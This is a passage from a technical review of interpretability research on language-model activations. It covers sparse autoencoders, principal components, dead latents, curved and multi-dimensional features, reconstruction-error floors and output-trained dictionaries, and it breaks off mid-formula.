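However, the SAE also has four times as many directions to choose from, and having more directions improves reconstruction even when they are meaningless. For example, Korznikov and colleagues' SAE with a frozen random decoder explained more than half of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's activations. A stricter test would train the same SAE on Gaussian data with the same covariance as the activations and measure how much of its lead remained. Even if the lead were much smaller on the Gaussian data, this would show only that the activations have sparse structure, since several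 different dictionaries could reconstruct them equally well.

### Attention outputs and dead latents

Most of this work concerns the residual stream, but researchers also train SAEs on what each attention layer adds to it. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) found that these additions are concentrated in fewer dimensions than the residual stream itself. They measured how evenly the vectors spread over dimensions using effective rank, which Gerasimov and colleagues applied to latents. It was about 60 per cent of the number of dimensions for attention outputs, compared with about 90 per cent for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

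Wang and colleagues removed vectors of extreme length before calculating the residual stream's effective rank, and so excluded most massive activations. Their effective rank of 90 per cent is therefore compatible with a PC1 that holds 97 per cent of the variance.

The difference also appears in the model's predictions. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, keeping 39 per cent of the attention output's dimensions prevented 99 per cent of the increase in loss caused by deleting that output entirely. Achieving the same recovery in the residual stream took 97 per cent of its dimensions. Much of the compression comes from the matrix that combines the outputs of the attention heads. In Qwen3-4B, however, the residual stream had a lower effective rank (990) than the attention output (1,122).

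SAEs trained on attention outputs also have many more dead latents. In SAEs with 32,768 latents, 64 of them active at a time, 55 per cent were dead for the attention output of layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 8 per cent for the residual stream. A likely reason is that the latents start with random directions. If a latent's direction lies mostly outside the subspace that the activations occupy, its value is rarely large enough to make it active, so training rarely adjusts it.

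Wang and colleagues tested a remedy based on this idea. They initialised every latent inside the subspace of the leading components and used an optimiser that updates only latents that have been active. In a dictionary of about a million latents, the share of dead latents fell from 87 per cent to below 1 per cent. This result supports their explanation, although they leave the exact mechanism open.

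Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, identified another cause of dead latents. If the average activation vector is long compared with the variation around it, a latent that points away from the average has a negative value on every input and never activates. Subtracting the average fixes this. A few layers, mainly in protein and genomic models, still had dead latents because the variance of their activations was concentrated in a few directions. Rescaling all the components to equal variance removed those too.

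A high number of dead latents is therefore not good evidence that there are no more features to find. For example, the shape of the activations and the SAE's initialization could account for some of the dead latents in the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet. A lower effective rank also doesn't rule out superposition. Attention outputs in Llama-3.1-8B still spread over about 2,500 dimensions, and more sparse features than that could overlap within them.

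### Context that changes slowly

PCA and SAEs both treat activation vectors as separate points, but neighbouring tokens in a text share a topic, a speaker and often a sentence. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a token's activation vector can be written as a combination of the vectors before it. The vectors of the previous 500 tokens accounted for up to 80 per cent of the variance. A random 500-dimensional subspace would capture about 22 per cent of the variance if the data were spread equally in all 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activation space.

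The number of dimensions over which activations vary also grew with position in the text, which may mean that later tokens carry more accumulated information. A TopK SAE, however, allows the same number of active latents at every position.

Lubana and colleagues show that the SAE loss amounts to assuming that the latents active on one token are independent of those active on the next, because it adds up a separate loss for each token. The loss doesn't encourage latents to stay active over many tokens, but it still allows them to, and some dense latents in Gemma 2 2B do follow a topic over long passages.

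To see what SAEs capture, Lubana and colleagues split the activations of Gemma-2-2B into a slowly changing and a quickly changing part with equal energy. They then scored how similar each part was to the SAE's latents, on a scale from 0 to 1. Standard SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37 for the slow part and 0.54 for the fast part. When they grouped the tokens of a story by their active latents, tokens tended to group with similar words from elsewhere in the story rather than with other tokens from the same event.

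Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, uses two codes. The first predicts as much of the current vector as possible from earlier tokens and has no sparsity penalty. The second is an ordinary sparse code for what remains. The predictive code scored 0.75 for the slow part, and the similarities between tokens in this code followed the events in a story. Together, the two codes reconstructed activations about as well as a standard SAE, and both methods explained 79 per cent of the variance on web text.

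The scores are equal, so reconstruction gives no reason to prefer one description over the other. The better match with events suggests that an ordinary SAE splits up some information that the model keeps together across tokens. This fits the idea that activations have a dense part and a sparse part, although the method assumes that division from the start. The result also doesn't show which directions within the slow part, if any, the model itself uses.

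### Leading components with a meaning

PC1 has a much clearer meaning in some studies because researchers apply PCA to vectors they have chosen for a purpose. The most detailed example is *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), which studied the characters that chat models can play. The researchers asked three models to answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, bard or ghost, with five instructions per role. They then averaged the activation vectors over the answers that fitted a role, and applied PCA to the resulting 377 to 463 role vectors.

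The first principal component (PC1) separated fantastical characters from roles that resemble an AI assistant, such as evaluator and reviewer. The models' default behaviour lay close to the assistant end of PC1 but near the middle of the other components. The order of the roles along PC1 was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Pushing activations away from the assistant end made the models take on other identities more readily, so PC1 affects behaviour in the way we would expect from the roles it separates.

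This PC1 is a different kind of direction from the one that massive activations produce. Lu and colleagues averaged activations over the tokens of each answer, which leaves out the first token of the text and smooths away most differences between individual words. They also gave every role the same questions. This left role as the main thing that varied, so it is unsurprising that the leading component describes roles. The experiment does show which difference between roles is largest, but that may depend on the list of roles. A list with more professions and fewer ghosts and bards could have a different PC1.

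The persona components explained only 19 to 34 per cent of the variance in activations from ordinary chat responses. The later components were also less consistent across models. PC2 was similar in Qwen and Llama but different in Gemma, and Gemma's PC3 was nearly perpendicular to those of the other two models. Principal components must be perpendicular to each other, so PC2 and PC3 may have no clear meaning even if PC1 does. Lu and colleagues used PC1 mainly as a clue to the assistant axis. For most experiments they defined the axis directly, as the difference between the average default vector and the average role vector. They recommend this definition for other models because PC1 may not match the assistant axis in every model.

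## Features that occupy several dimensions or lie on curves

PCA and ordinary SAEs describe activations with single directions, but a list of directions can't be unique if some features fill a plane or run along a curve. Language models contain clear examples of such features, but it is less clear how common they are and how many of the problems with SAEs they explain.

### Circles for weekdays and months

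Any two features can be written together as one two-dimensional feature, so we need a definition of when a feature really has two dimensions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its axes splits it in either of these ways:

- into two independent parts, as might be possible for the latitude and longitude of place names;
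- into two parts that never occur together, as might be possible for breeds of dog if each breed has its own direction.

A circle is irreducible under this definition. Its coordinates (cos θ, sin θ) are not independent, because knowing the first leaves at most two possible values for the second. Both are also nonzero at almost every angle, and rotating the axes changes neither fact. A dense subspace with a Gaussian distribution is reducible, because there are always axes along which its coordinates are independent.

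Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features with ordinary SAEs. They expected an SAE to cover a plane with many latents that have similar decoder directions, so they grouped latents by cosine similarity. They rebuilt activation vectors from one group at a time and plotted the results along their principal components. In GPT-2, the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. Mistral 7B had circles for weekdays and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components because the first measured how strongly the feature was active, so the whole shape is more like a cone.

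To test whether models use the circles, the researchers asked questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions. The researchers then moved the point for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation vector to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector.

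Two one-dimensional features in the same plane might also produce this result, so Engels and colleagues also moved the point to positions across the plane and found that Mistral's answer changed with the angle. This is good evidence that the model uses the two coordinates together. But GPT-2 also has a weekday circle and answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, so a circle alone doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

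Such clear shapes were also rare. Of about 2,000 groups of latents in Mistral, only the weekday and month groups looked clearly interesting. Engels and colleagues don't know whether multi-dimensional features are rare or their method misses most of them, for example because the features have more than two dimensions.

### A curve that counts characters

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text by using a curve that represents the number of characters in the current line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) averaged the model's activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The averages followed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95 per cent of their variance. A linear probe still predicted the count almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985, so a successful linear probe is poor evidence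 that a feature is one-dimensional.

Removing these six dimensions worsened predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. Moving the activation to the point on the curve for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

A curve is useful here because of how attention compares two quantities. An attention head multiplies vectors by its weights and takes their dot product. If the character count c and the line width w were each stored along a single direction, the comparison would depend on the product c × w, which simply grows as the line gets longer. If they are stored as angles on a circle, the head can rotate one of them before comparing, which gives a score proportional to

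cos(θ_c − θ_w + δ),

where δ is the rotation. This score can peak when the count is slightly below the width. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the real curves. In the residual stream, the directions for counts and widths had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After the head's rotation, it was close to 1 for counts slightly below the width.

The group also described the curve with ten latents from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE. Each latent was active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Two or three were active at a time, and together the ten reconstructed the curve closely. Dictionaries of different sizes contained similar latents, although some split by line width. The ten latents and the curve describe the same representation, but the rotation is much easier to understand from the curve.

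### Capturing a curve or tiling it

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, generalise these examples. They model an activation vector as

h = m₁ + m₂ + … ,

where each term is a point on a different manifold, meaning a smooth curve or surface, and only a few of the model's many manifolds contribute to any one vector. The usual sum of directions is the special case where every manifold is a straight line. The number of latents needed depends on how many dimensions a manifold fills, not on how many quantities describe a position on it. A circle has one angle but fills two dimensions.

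An SAE can represent a manifold by capturing it with a small, fixed group of latents, or by tiling it with latents that are active in different places. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tiling, shattering and dilution:

| | Number of latents | Latents active at one point | Activity of the latents together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | About the number of dimensions | The same group everywhere | They are active together |
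| Shattering | Many more | One or a few, which differ between regions | They exclude one another |
| Dilution | Many more | Several, in overlapping groups | Mixed |

Their recovery theorem gives conditions for capture. Suppose that a manifold fills k dimensions, that k latents in the dictionary span exactly those dimensions, and that the SAE reconstructs the manifold with a small error. If the dictionary's mutual coherence satisfies

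μ < 1/(2k − 1),

then an idealised decoder captures the manifold with an error of the same order. This is the coherence test for a unique sparse code, written another way. It requires μ to be below 0.33 for a plane and below 0.09 for the six dimensions of the character-count curve.

The theorem is of limited use for real SAEs. It assumes that the right k latents are already in the dictionary, and it replaces the SAE's encoder with a stronger algorithm that chooses latents one at a time. A dictionary that tiles even one circle with eight evenly spaced latents violates the condition, because neighbouring latents have a similarity of 0.71. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structuring Sparsity* that latents that cannot be negative cover only a cone rather than a whole subspace. A circle around the origin therefore needs at least three such latents, not two.

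To see what trained SAEs do, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data in 128 dimensions from 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres, spirals and line segments. Each data point was the sum of points on four of them. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active for each data point. SAEs with few active latents used the same latents for unrelated manifolds, while those with many spread each manifold over redundant latents. The SAEs captured the manifolds best with about 4 active latents, but the latents grouped most clearly by manifold with 8 to 16. The range of 8 to 16 matches the data better, because four of these manifolds together span about ten dimensions on average.

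### Curves in Llama's dictionaries

Bhalla and colleagues then examined SAEs of five designs trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They chose nine properties, such as temperature, colour, age and year, and for each one wrote or collected texts in which mainly that property varied. They then added latents one by one and measured how much of the property's manifold the latents reconstructed. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold fills, so they describe the SAEs as diluting manifolds rather than capturing them.

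Some latents for years are active on years with the same last digit, and others indicate the decade, so it takes both kinds to identify a year. These latents are hard to describe as simply tiling the curve, because a latent for the last digit responds in many separate places along it. Last digit and decade could be separate features that the model combines.

If a manifold is spread over many latents, researchers must work out which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues fitted an Ising model to the latents' on-off patterns. The model gives each pair of latents a coupling, which is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after accounting for how often each is active and for the influence of the other latents. A strong coupling of either sign suggests that the two latents describe the same manifold.

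In a test on nine latents, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature, the Ising couplings grouped the latents correctly, while cosine similarity between decoder directions did not. The sample is small, though, and Engels and colleagues had used cosine similarity to find the calendar circles. Without labels, the Ising method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and a new one for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues consider the method an unreliable workaround because dilution blurs the couplings.

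### Testing tiling as an explanation

Bhalla and colleagues argue that tiling explains several known problems with SAEs. Tiling can clearly cause splitting, because a larger dictionary can divide a curve into shorter pieces. It could also make dictionaries differ between seeds, since the pieces can start anywhere along the curve.

Steering with a single latent could fail because it moves the activation vector off the curve. Suppose the weekdays lie evenly on a circle of radius 1 and we want to change Monday to Thursday. If we add the Thursday vector to the Monday vector, the result points halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday and is only 0.45 from the centre. To reach Thursday, we would also have to subtract the Monday vector. In Llama, moving activations along the curve from one average to the next changed the output smoothly, for example from "cold" to "warm". This fits the explanation,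 but it doesn't show that curvature is why single latents often steer badly.

Comparisons across seeds give mixed evidence for tiling. Bhalla and colleagues found that different SAEs had very different decoder directions but agreed closely on the shape of each manifold. However, all the SAEs in their main comparisons explained more than 85 per cent of the variance, and good reconstructions must preserve the shapes whatever latents produce them. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents share a reproducible subspace, which tiling also predicts. But the typical unstable latents in their study responded to word beginnings, which don't form an obvious curve.

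Tiled circles can't explain why so many latents lack a match between runs. If two runs each cover a circle with eight evenly spaced latents, every latent lies within 22.5 degrees of one in the other run, so their similarity is at least 0.92, far above the usual threshold of 0.7 for a match. Even with four latents per circle, the similarity is at least about 0.71. Shapes that fill more dimensions allow lower similarities. In three dimensions, if one run has latents pointing both ways along three perpendicular axes, a latent from the other run can lie 55 degrees from the nearest one, which gives a similarity of only 0.58.

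Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs for a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. More latents recurred across three seeds, and steering succeeded about twice as often. The language model's geometry was the same with and without the penalty, so it can't be the only reason that latents vary between seeds or that steering fails. The penalty might, however, make training produce the same tiling more often.

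### Do curves use up the dictionary?

If an SAE can always reduce its loss a little by adding another tile to a common curve, it may do so instead of learning rarer features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, analysed this with a simple model. An SAE with N latents assigns nᵢ of them to feature i so as to minimise

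p₁L(n₁) + p₂L(n₂) + … ,

where pᵢ is how often the feature occurs and L(n) is the loss that remains when n latents represent it. They assume that pᵢ falls in proportion to i^−(1+α) and that L(n) falls in proportion to n^−β.

If β is larger than α, extra tiles soon stop being useful, and the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). For α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents would find only about five times as many features. In one simulation, one very common manifold took up most of the dictionary, and an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

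Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of the manifolds. In tests on artificial data, SAEs kept benefiting from more latents, up to at least 10,000, when the points lay on a hollow sphere in many dimensions. But when feature strength also varied, so that the points filled a thick shell, the benefit stopped at about two latents per dimension. The SAE had apparently learned a pair of opposite latents for each axis, capturing the subspace instead of tiling it. Michaud and colleagues consider varying strength more realistic, and the calendar cones in GPT-2 support this view.

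They also looked for signs of heavy tiling in public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Thousands of latents on one small manifold would have to point in nearly the same directions, but few latents had such close neighbours. In one SAE with a small cluster of near-duplicates, each latent's nearest neighbour was dead.

Their estimate of α is less convincing. They measured how quickly latents' frequencies fall with rank, found exponents of 0.57 and 0.74, and took these to imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is 1 + α, so α would be negative, which would rule out the harmful case. The evidence is against curves using up most of a dictionary, although nobody has tested curves that ripple through many dimensions, as the character count does.

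### Why the arrangement of directions matters

Jake Mendel argued in 2024 that superposition leaves important structure in the activations unexplained, even if SAEs work perfectly. If we had a flawless dictionary and could describe what every latent means and when it is active, we could build substitute activations by assigning each latent a random direction nearly perpendicular to the rest. These substitutes would satisfy the superposition hypothesis but lose the order of the weekdays around their circle, which later layers may need.

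In real dictionaries, related latents tend to point in similar directions, and a latent's narrower versions lie near one another. The simplest version of superposition doesn't explain this. Under that version, directions overlap only because there are too few dimensions to keep them apart, so it shouldn't matter which ones overlap. Listing the similarity between every pair of directions wouldn't explain the arrangement either, because those similarities determine it up to a rotation, so the list would only restate it.

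Mendel considered three possibilities: a separate explanation for each shape, a general theory added to superposition, and a theory that replaces superposition. He thought the third quite likely. On that view, SAEs might succeed merely because texts with similar meanings form clusters, which any good theory of activations would predict.

In the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition, however, features that occurred together ended up side by side. This shows that the statistics of the data can shape how features are arranged, though it doesn't explain how a model computes with that arrangement.

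### Small subspaces instead of single directions

A more conservative reply keeps superposition and drops only the assumption that each feature has one dimension. Engels and colleagues propose that activation vectors are sums of a few irreducible features, each in its own small subspace, with different subspaces nearly perpendicular. Each calendar circle would then be a single feature, and the order of the days of the week, for example, would be part of that feature rather than an unexplained relation between seven latents.

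Fel and colleagues turned this idea into a method, the block-sparse featurizer. It works like a TopK SAE but selects whole blocks of directions, and it can use any combination of directions within an active block. It also takes fewer bits to record which parts of the code are active. Choosing 10 blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, while choosing 30 separate latents out of 3,000 takes about 239.

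On artificial sums of manifolds, single blocks explained 93 to 97 per cent of the variance of the matching manifold, compared with about 53 per cent for a TopK SAE. Fel and colleagues' results on trained networks all come from image models. In one, DINOv3, blocks used about three dimensions on average even when 16 were available. For language models, Dalili and Mahdavi developed their subspace method partly because days, months and colours form circles that ordinary SAEs split.

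Splitting and instability persist with larger units. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, trained ten block-sparse featurizers on artificial data with 128 features, half of them straight and half curved. When a featurizer failed to recover a feature in one block, it usually divided the feature between two, and the affected features changed with the seed. Every feature fit in one block in at least one run, so the method could represent them all. Splitting occurred even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. A rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77 to 90 per cent.

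All the blocks had three dimensions. When Jerpelea and Ananthram mixed blocks of one, two and three dimensions, training failed to match them to features of the right size, although the correct assignment would have had a lower loss. Researchers who use this method therefore have to choose the number of dimensions in advance.

Blocks address only part of Mendel's objection, because they explain how directions are arranged within a feature but not why the subspaces of related features lie close together. Any rotation of a block's axes works equally well, so the activations can at best determine a list of subspaces and the shapes inside them.

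## What sparse dictionaries leave unexplained

As Delisle and Tan showed for PC1, SAEs with quite different latents can reconstruct the same activations perfectly, so perfect reconstruction would not show that an SAE had found the model's own features. Reconstruction error is still some evidence of incompleteness, because it contains whatever the latents can't rebuild. This error is substantial even for very large dictionaries, and researchers disagree about whether it consists of further sparse features or something else.

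### Two ways to measure the error

The standard measure is unexplained variance, which compares an SAE with a method that always guesses the average activation vector, h̄:

unexplained variance = (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

A perfect SAE scores 0, and one that does no better than predicting the average activation scores 1. An SAE can have a low score and still make large errors outside the first principal component (PC1).

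Researchers also replace the activation vector with its reconstruction while the model runs, and record how much the prediction loss rises. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Its reconstructions recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss added by setting the activations to zero. Even a poor SAE scores well on this measure, because setting the whole residual stream to zero ruins the predictions. If the normal loss were 2 and zeroing raised it to 12, a recovery of 98.2 per cent would still leave a loss of 2.18. Gao and colleagues therefore prefer to measure the compute needed to train a language model to the same loss. For GPT-4 with the SAE inserted, this was 10 per cent of GPT-4's own training compute.

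The missing part therefore affects the model's predictions, but losing it may not be unusually harmful for its size. In 2024 Wes Gurnee found that SAE errors raised the loss more than random changes of the same length. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports that later studies found no such difference when the random change pointed from one real activation vector to another.

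### How the error falls as dictionaries grow

Gao and colleagues found that the error follows a power law plus a constant:

unexplained variance = A × n^(−α) + B,

where n is the number of latents. Each tenfold increase in n shrinks the first term by the same factor, while B is a floor that more latents don't reduce. The researchers had not expected a floor, but the curve fitted much better with one.

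In their fit for GPT-4, α and B depend on k, the number of active latents. With 32 active latents, α is about 0.16 and B about 0.20. With 128, they are about 0.22 and 0.18. For 16 million latents with 32 active, the formula gives an unexplained variance of 0.30, two thirds of which is the floor, B. If activations were entirely sparse, we would expect the floor to disappear once k was large enough to cover every feature active on a token. It barely falls between k = 32 and k = 128, though 128 may still be too few.

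Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on random Gaussian vectors as an example of unstructured data, using 768 dimensions to match GPT-2 small. The exponent relating error to the number of latents was about −0.04, compared with −0.26 for GPT-2's activations. Using ten times as many latents therefore removes about 9 per cent of the error on Gaussian data, but about 45 per cent of the reducible error on GPT-2.

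This is evidence that GPT-2's activations have structure that Gaussian data lack and that a larger dictionary can use. It also suggests that the error on any Gaussian part of the activations would fall so slowly that it would look like a floor. As a dictionary grows from 1,000 to 1 million latents, an error with an exponent of −0.26 falls to a sixth of its original size, while one with an exponent of −0.04 falls only to three quarters. Gao and colleagues suspect that activations contain a range of components, from highly structured to pure noise. The comparison would be stronger if the Gaussian data had the same covariance as the activations, since data concentrated in fewer dimensions are easier to reconstruct.

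Rare features could also make the error fall slowly. Michaud and colleagues consider on-off features whose frequency is proportional to i^−(1+α), where i is a feature's frequency rank. An SAE with n latents does best by learning the n most common features, and the error from the rest is proportional to n^−α. This error approaches zero as n grows, but if α were 0.05, ten times as many latents would remove only 11 per cent of it. A nearly flat error curve is therefore weak evidence for a dense component.

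### What the error contains

Engels and colleagues studied the error vectors of public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map that predicts the error, h − ĥ, from the activation vector h. On new tokens, the map predicted 15 to 72 per cent of the variance in the error, averaged over the vector's entries. It predicted less of the variance for SAEs with more latents or more active latents.

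The result suggests that SAEs miss whole directions, and that larger SAEs miss fewer. If an SAE leaves out a dimension entirely, the error in that dimension is the activation's own value there, which a linear map of the activation predicts perfectly. Errors from activating the wrong latents depend on the activation in a more complicated way.

A linear probe also predicted 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in the error's squared length, which is consistent with the dictionary missing some sparse features. If the error is a sum of perpendicular on-off features, each active feature adds a fixed amount to the squared length, and a linear probe can add up these amounts. By contrast, no linear function of a zero-centred Gaussian quantity x can predict x², because x² is the same for x and −x.

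Engels and colleagues explain both results with a model in which each activation vector is a sum of sparse features and a dense part. The error then has three sources:

h − ĥ = missing features + dense part + introduced error.

The introduced error comes from mistakes the SAE makes about features it has learned. The dense part could be noise or nonlinear features, but by assumption it doesn't fit into a few dimensions, unlike the small dense subspaces that SAEs can represent with dense latents. A model could have such a subspace even if the SAE's error had no dense part.

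For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues give the fitted curve as

unexplained variance = 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317).

With 16,384 latents, this is 0.186 + 0.125, or about 0.31. With 1,048,576 latents, it is 0.186 + 0.033, or about 0.22. Sixteen times as many latents, about 17 million, would lower it only to 0.20.

The error that the linear map could not predict stayed roughly constant as these dictionaries grew, so almost all of the improvement came from the predictable error. Engels and colleagues therefore think the predictable error consists mostly of missing features and the dense part, while the unpredictable error is mostly introduced error. In some other layers, however, the unpredictable error also shrank somewhat.

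To test this interpretation, they used an SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations, since these are sparse sums of known directions. They added noise to the SAE's input to imitate a dense part, and to its output to imitate introduced error. Their estimates of the dense part and the introduced error had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the added noise. But the method failed on sums of random directions, even without noise, so it relies on some structure in SAE reconstructions that real activations may not share.

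The two parts of the error differ in the expected way, but only slightly. A new SAE trained on the unpredictable part left 59 per cent of its variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the predictable part, and the latents it learned were slightly harder to interpret. Both parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so neither is noise that has no effect on the model's predictions.

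### Separating the explanations

There are at least five possible reasons for the remaining error. The table lists a test for each one.

| Explanation | Test | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Rare features are missing from the dictionary | Add latents and training data, then check whether the new latents detect rare concepts | The predictable error shrinks in larger SAEs |
| Shrinkage makes active latents too weak | Keep the same active latents and refit only their strengths | Strengths rise on average in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK SAEs |
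| A weak encoder activates the wrong latents | Keep the dictionary and choose latents with a stronger algorithm | Total error falls by 3 to 5 per cent, while the unpredictable part hardly changes |
| Curved features don't fit single directions | Replace latents with groups that span whole curves, using equally many active directions | Curvature predicts the remaining error on artificial data |
| Dense structure needs too many active latents | Add a linear channel that is always on, and compare it with an SAE that has equally many extra active latents | Gaussian data produce a nearly flat curve |

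The first test needs the check on concepts because extra latents also reduce the error on curves by splitting them into shorter pieces. New latents that detect rare words would favour the first explanation, and ones that cover narrower ranges of a familiar quantity would favour the fourth. A stronger algorithm also corrects latent strengths, so researchers should run the shrinkage test first and credit the encoder only with any further improvement.

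Shrinkage and weak encoders seem to explain only a small part of the error in modern SAEs. Reconstructions from the Gemma SAEs are about 10 per cent shorter than the original activations. If the linear map predicted the error only from this shrinkage, the predicted error would point in nearly the same direction as the activation, but Engels and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.5. Missing rare features almost certainly contribute, since SAEs recover rare features poorly even in data where the features were planted. No one has yet compared all five explanations on the same SAEs.

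The most detailed evidence on curvature comes from *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied 844 public SAEs covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and measured how much extra latents reduced the error in each layer. They measured curvature as how far nearby activation vectors depart from a flat plane. In the 9B model, this measure alone accounted for 93 per cent of the variation between layers.

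Curvature and the number of dimensions rise together in these models, so the group also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces where the two varied independently. The number of dimensions mainly determined how fast the error fell, and curvature mainly determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary. The effect of curvature makes sense because a few active latents span a flat subspace, and a curved surface bends away from it.

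It is less clear that curvature causes the floor in Gemma. Nearby tokens would also depart from a flat plane if they had different sparse features active, so the curvature measure may partly reflect ordinary sparse structure. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly, but those surfaces had at most 16 dimensions and the SAEs could use 32 latents at a time. Flat, dense data with hundreds of dimensions could also leave a large error.

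### Why a fitted floor is not a proof

In principle, a large enough SAE can reconstruct any data with one active latent per token, because it can have a latent for every direction. With no limit on dictionary size, the floor on unexplained variance is therefore zero, even for Gaussian noise. Such a dictionary would be useless and impossibly large, since explaining 90 per cent of isotropic Gaussian variance this way in 768 dimensions would take more than 10³⁸⁰ latents. But because the floor is zero, the constant in a fitted curve describes only the range of sizes that researchers have tried, and can't establish that there is a part of the activations that no dictionary could reconstruct.

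A constant is also hard to distinguish from a slow decline within that range. An error that scales with the Gaussian exponent of −0.04 falls by only 15 per cent between 16,384 and 1,048,576 latents. Zaher and colleagues could estimate a floor in only six of Gemma's 68 layers, because most layers had SAEs of only two sizes. They leave open whether the remaining error would persist in much larger dictionaries.

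Too little training may also make the reconstruction error appear to reach a floor. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training an SAE grew in proportion to about n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. Ten times as many latents therefore needed only about 4.5 times as many tokens, or less than half as many per latent. They point out that this trend must eventually break down. If developers don't then train their largest SAEs for longer than the trend predicts, the error will level off whatever the activations contain. Templeton and colleagues found no such levelling off for Claude 3 Sonnet when they increased latents and training steps together. Their loss fell roughly as a power law in compute over the range they tested, but it included the sparsity penalty as well as the reconstruction error.

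### Errors along a circuit

Researchers who trace circuits need to know how much of a computation passes through what the dictionary misses. They draw a graph of how latents influence one another between the input tokens and the output, and add error nodes for the missing part. Shi and colleagues describe results that Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025 for an 18-layer model. With a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million latents, 61 per cent of the paths, weighted by strength, avoided every error node. With a separate transcoder for each layer and the same total number of latents, 37 per cent did.

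Much of this improvement may come from shorter paths, which have fewer steps where an error can occur. The average length fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3, while a score based on single connections rose only from 0.78 to 0.80. If these scores were roughly the chances of avoiding an error at each step, the chance of an error-free path would be 0.78^3.7, or 40 per cent, in the first case and 0.80^2.3, or 60 per cent, in the second. The reported figures are close to these, at 37 and 61 per cent.

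The 39 per cent therefore can't be compared with an unexplained variance of 0.39. Unexplained variance measures the size of the error at one place in the model, while the path score also depends on how often errors occur along the path and how strongly they affect later layers. Anthropic's researchers also judged whether their graphs explained each prompt satisfactorily, and the graphs did so for about a quarter of the prompts tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. No formula converts one of these measures into another, because a small part of the activation can have a large effect on the output.

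## Which directions change the model's behaviour

Variance and reconstruction error describe the activation vectors, while interventions test which directions affect the model's behaviour. A direction along which activations vary a great deal may have little effect on later layers, and one along which they hardly vary may have a large effect.

### A leading component with little effect

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tested whether GPT-2 small uses PC1 of the activations that enter layer 10. The readout along PC1 is extreme at the first token of a text, less extreme at the markers between documents, and much smaller elsewhere. At every position after the first, they replaced this readout with one from another text. The KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the replacement,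 which would be 0 if they were identical, was only 0.01, lower than for any other component in the top 30.

An ordinary SAE reproduced PC1 accurately at every position. On a map that places similar latents close together, 593 of its latents formed a group that pointed partly away from PC1. The same region held only 2 latents from an SAE trained to preserve the model's outputs and later activations. This second SAE reproduced the PC1 readout almost perfectly at the first token (a correlation of 0.996) but poorly elsewhere (0.262). It had about 25,000 live latents and the ordinary SAE had about 33,000, so dictionary size can't explain the difference.

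Delisle and Tan's results for Llama-3.1-8B are consistent with this, since the model depends on having the massive value at the right position but not on how that value varies between texts. Errors along PC1 increase the reconstruction loss whether or not they affect the model's behaviour, which probably explains most of the 593 latents. Some of those latents were individually interpretable, though, so they may also carry other information.

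### Training SAEs on the model's output

To avoid spending latents on directions that the model ignores, Braun and colleagues changed the training target. In place of the usual reconstruction error, their output-trained SAE compares the model's outputs, and minimises

KL(output with ĥ, output with h) + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …),

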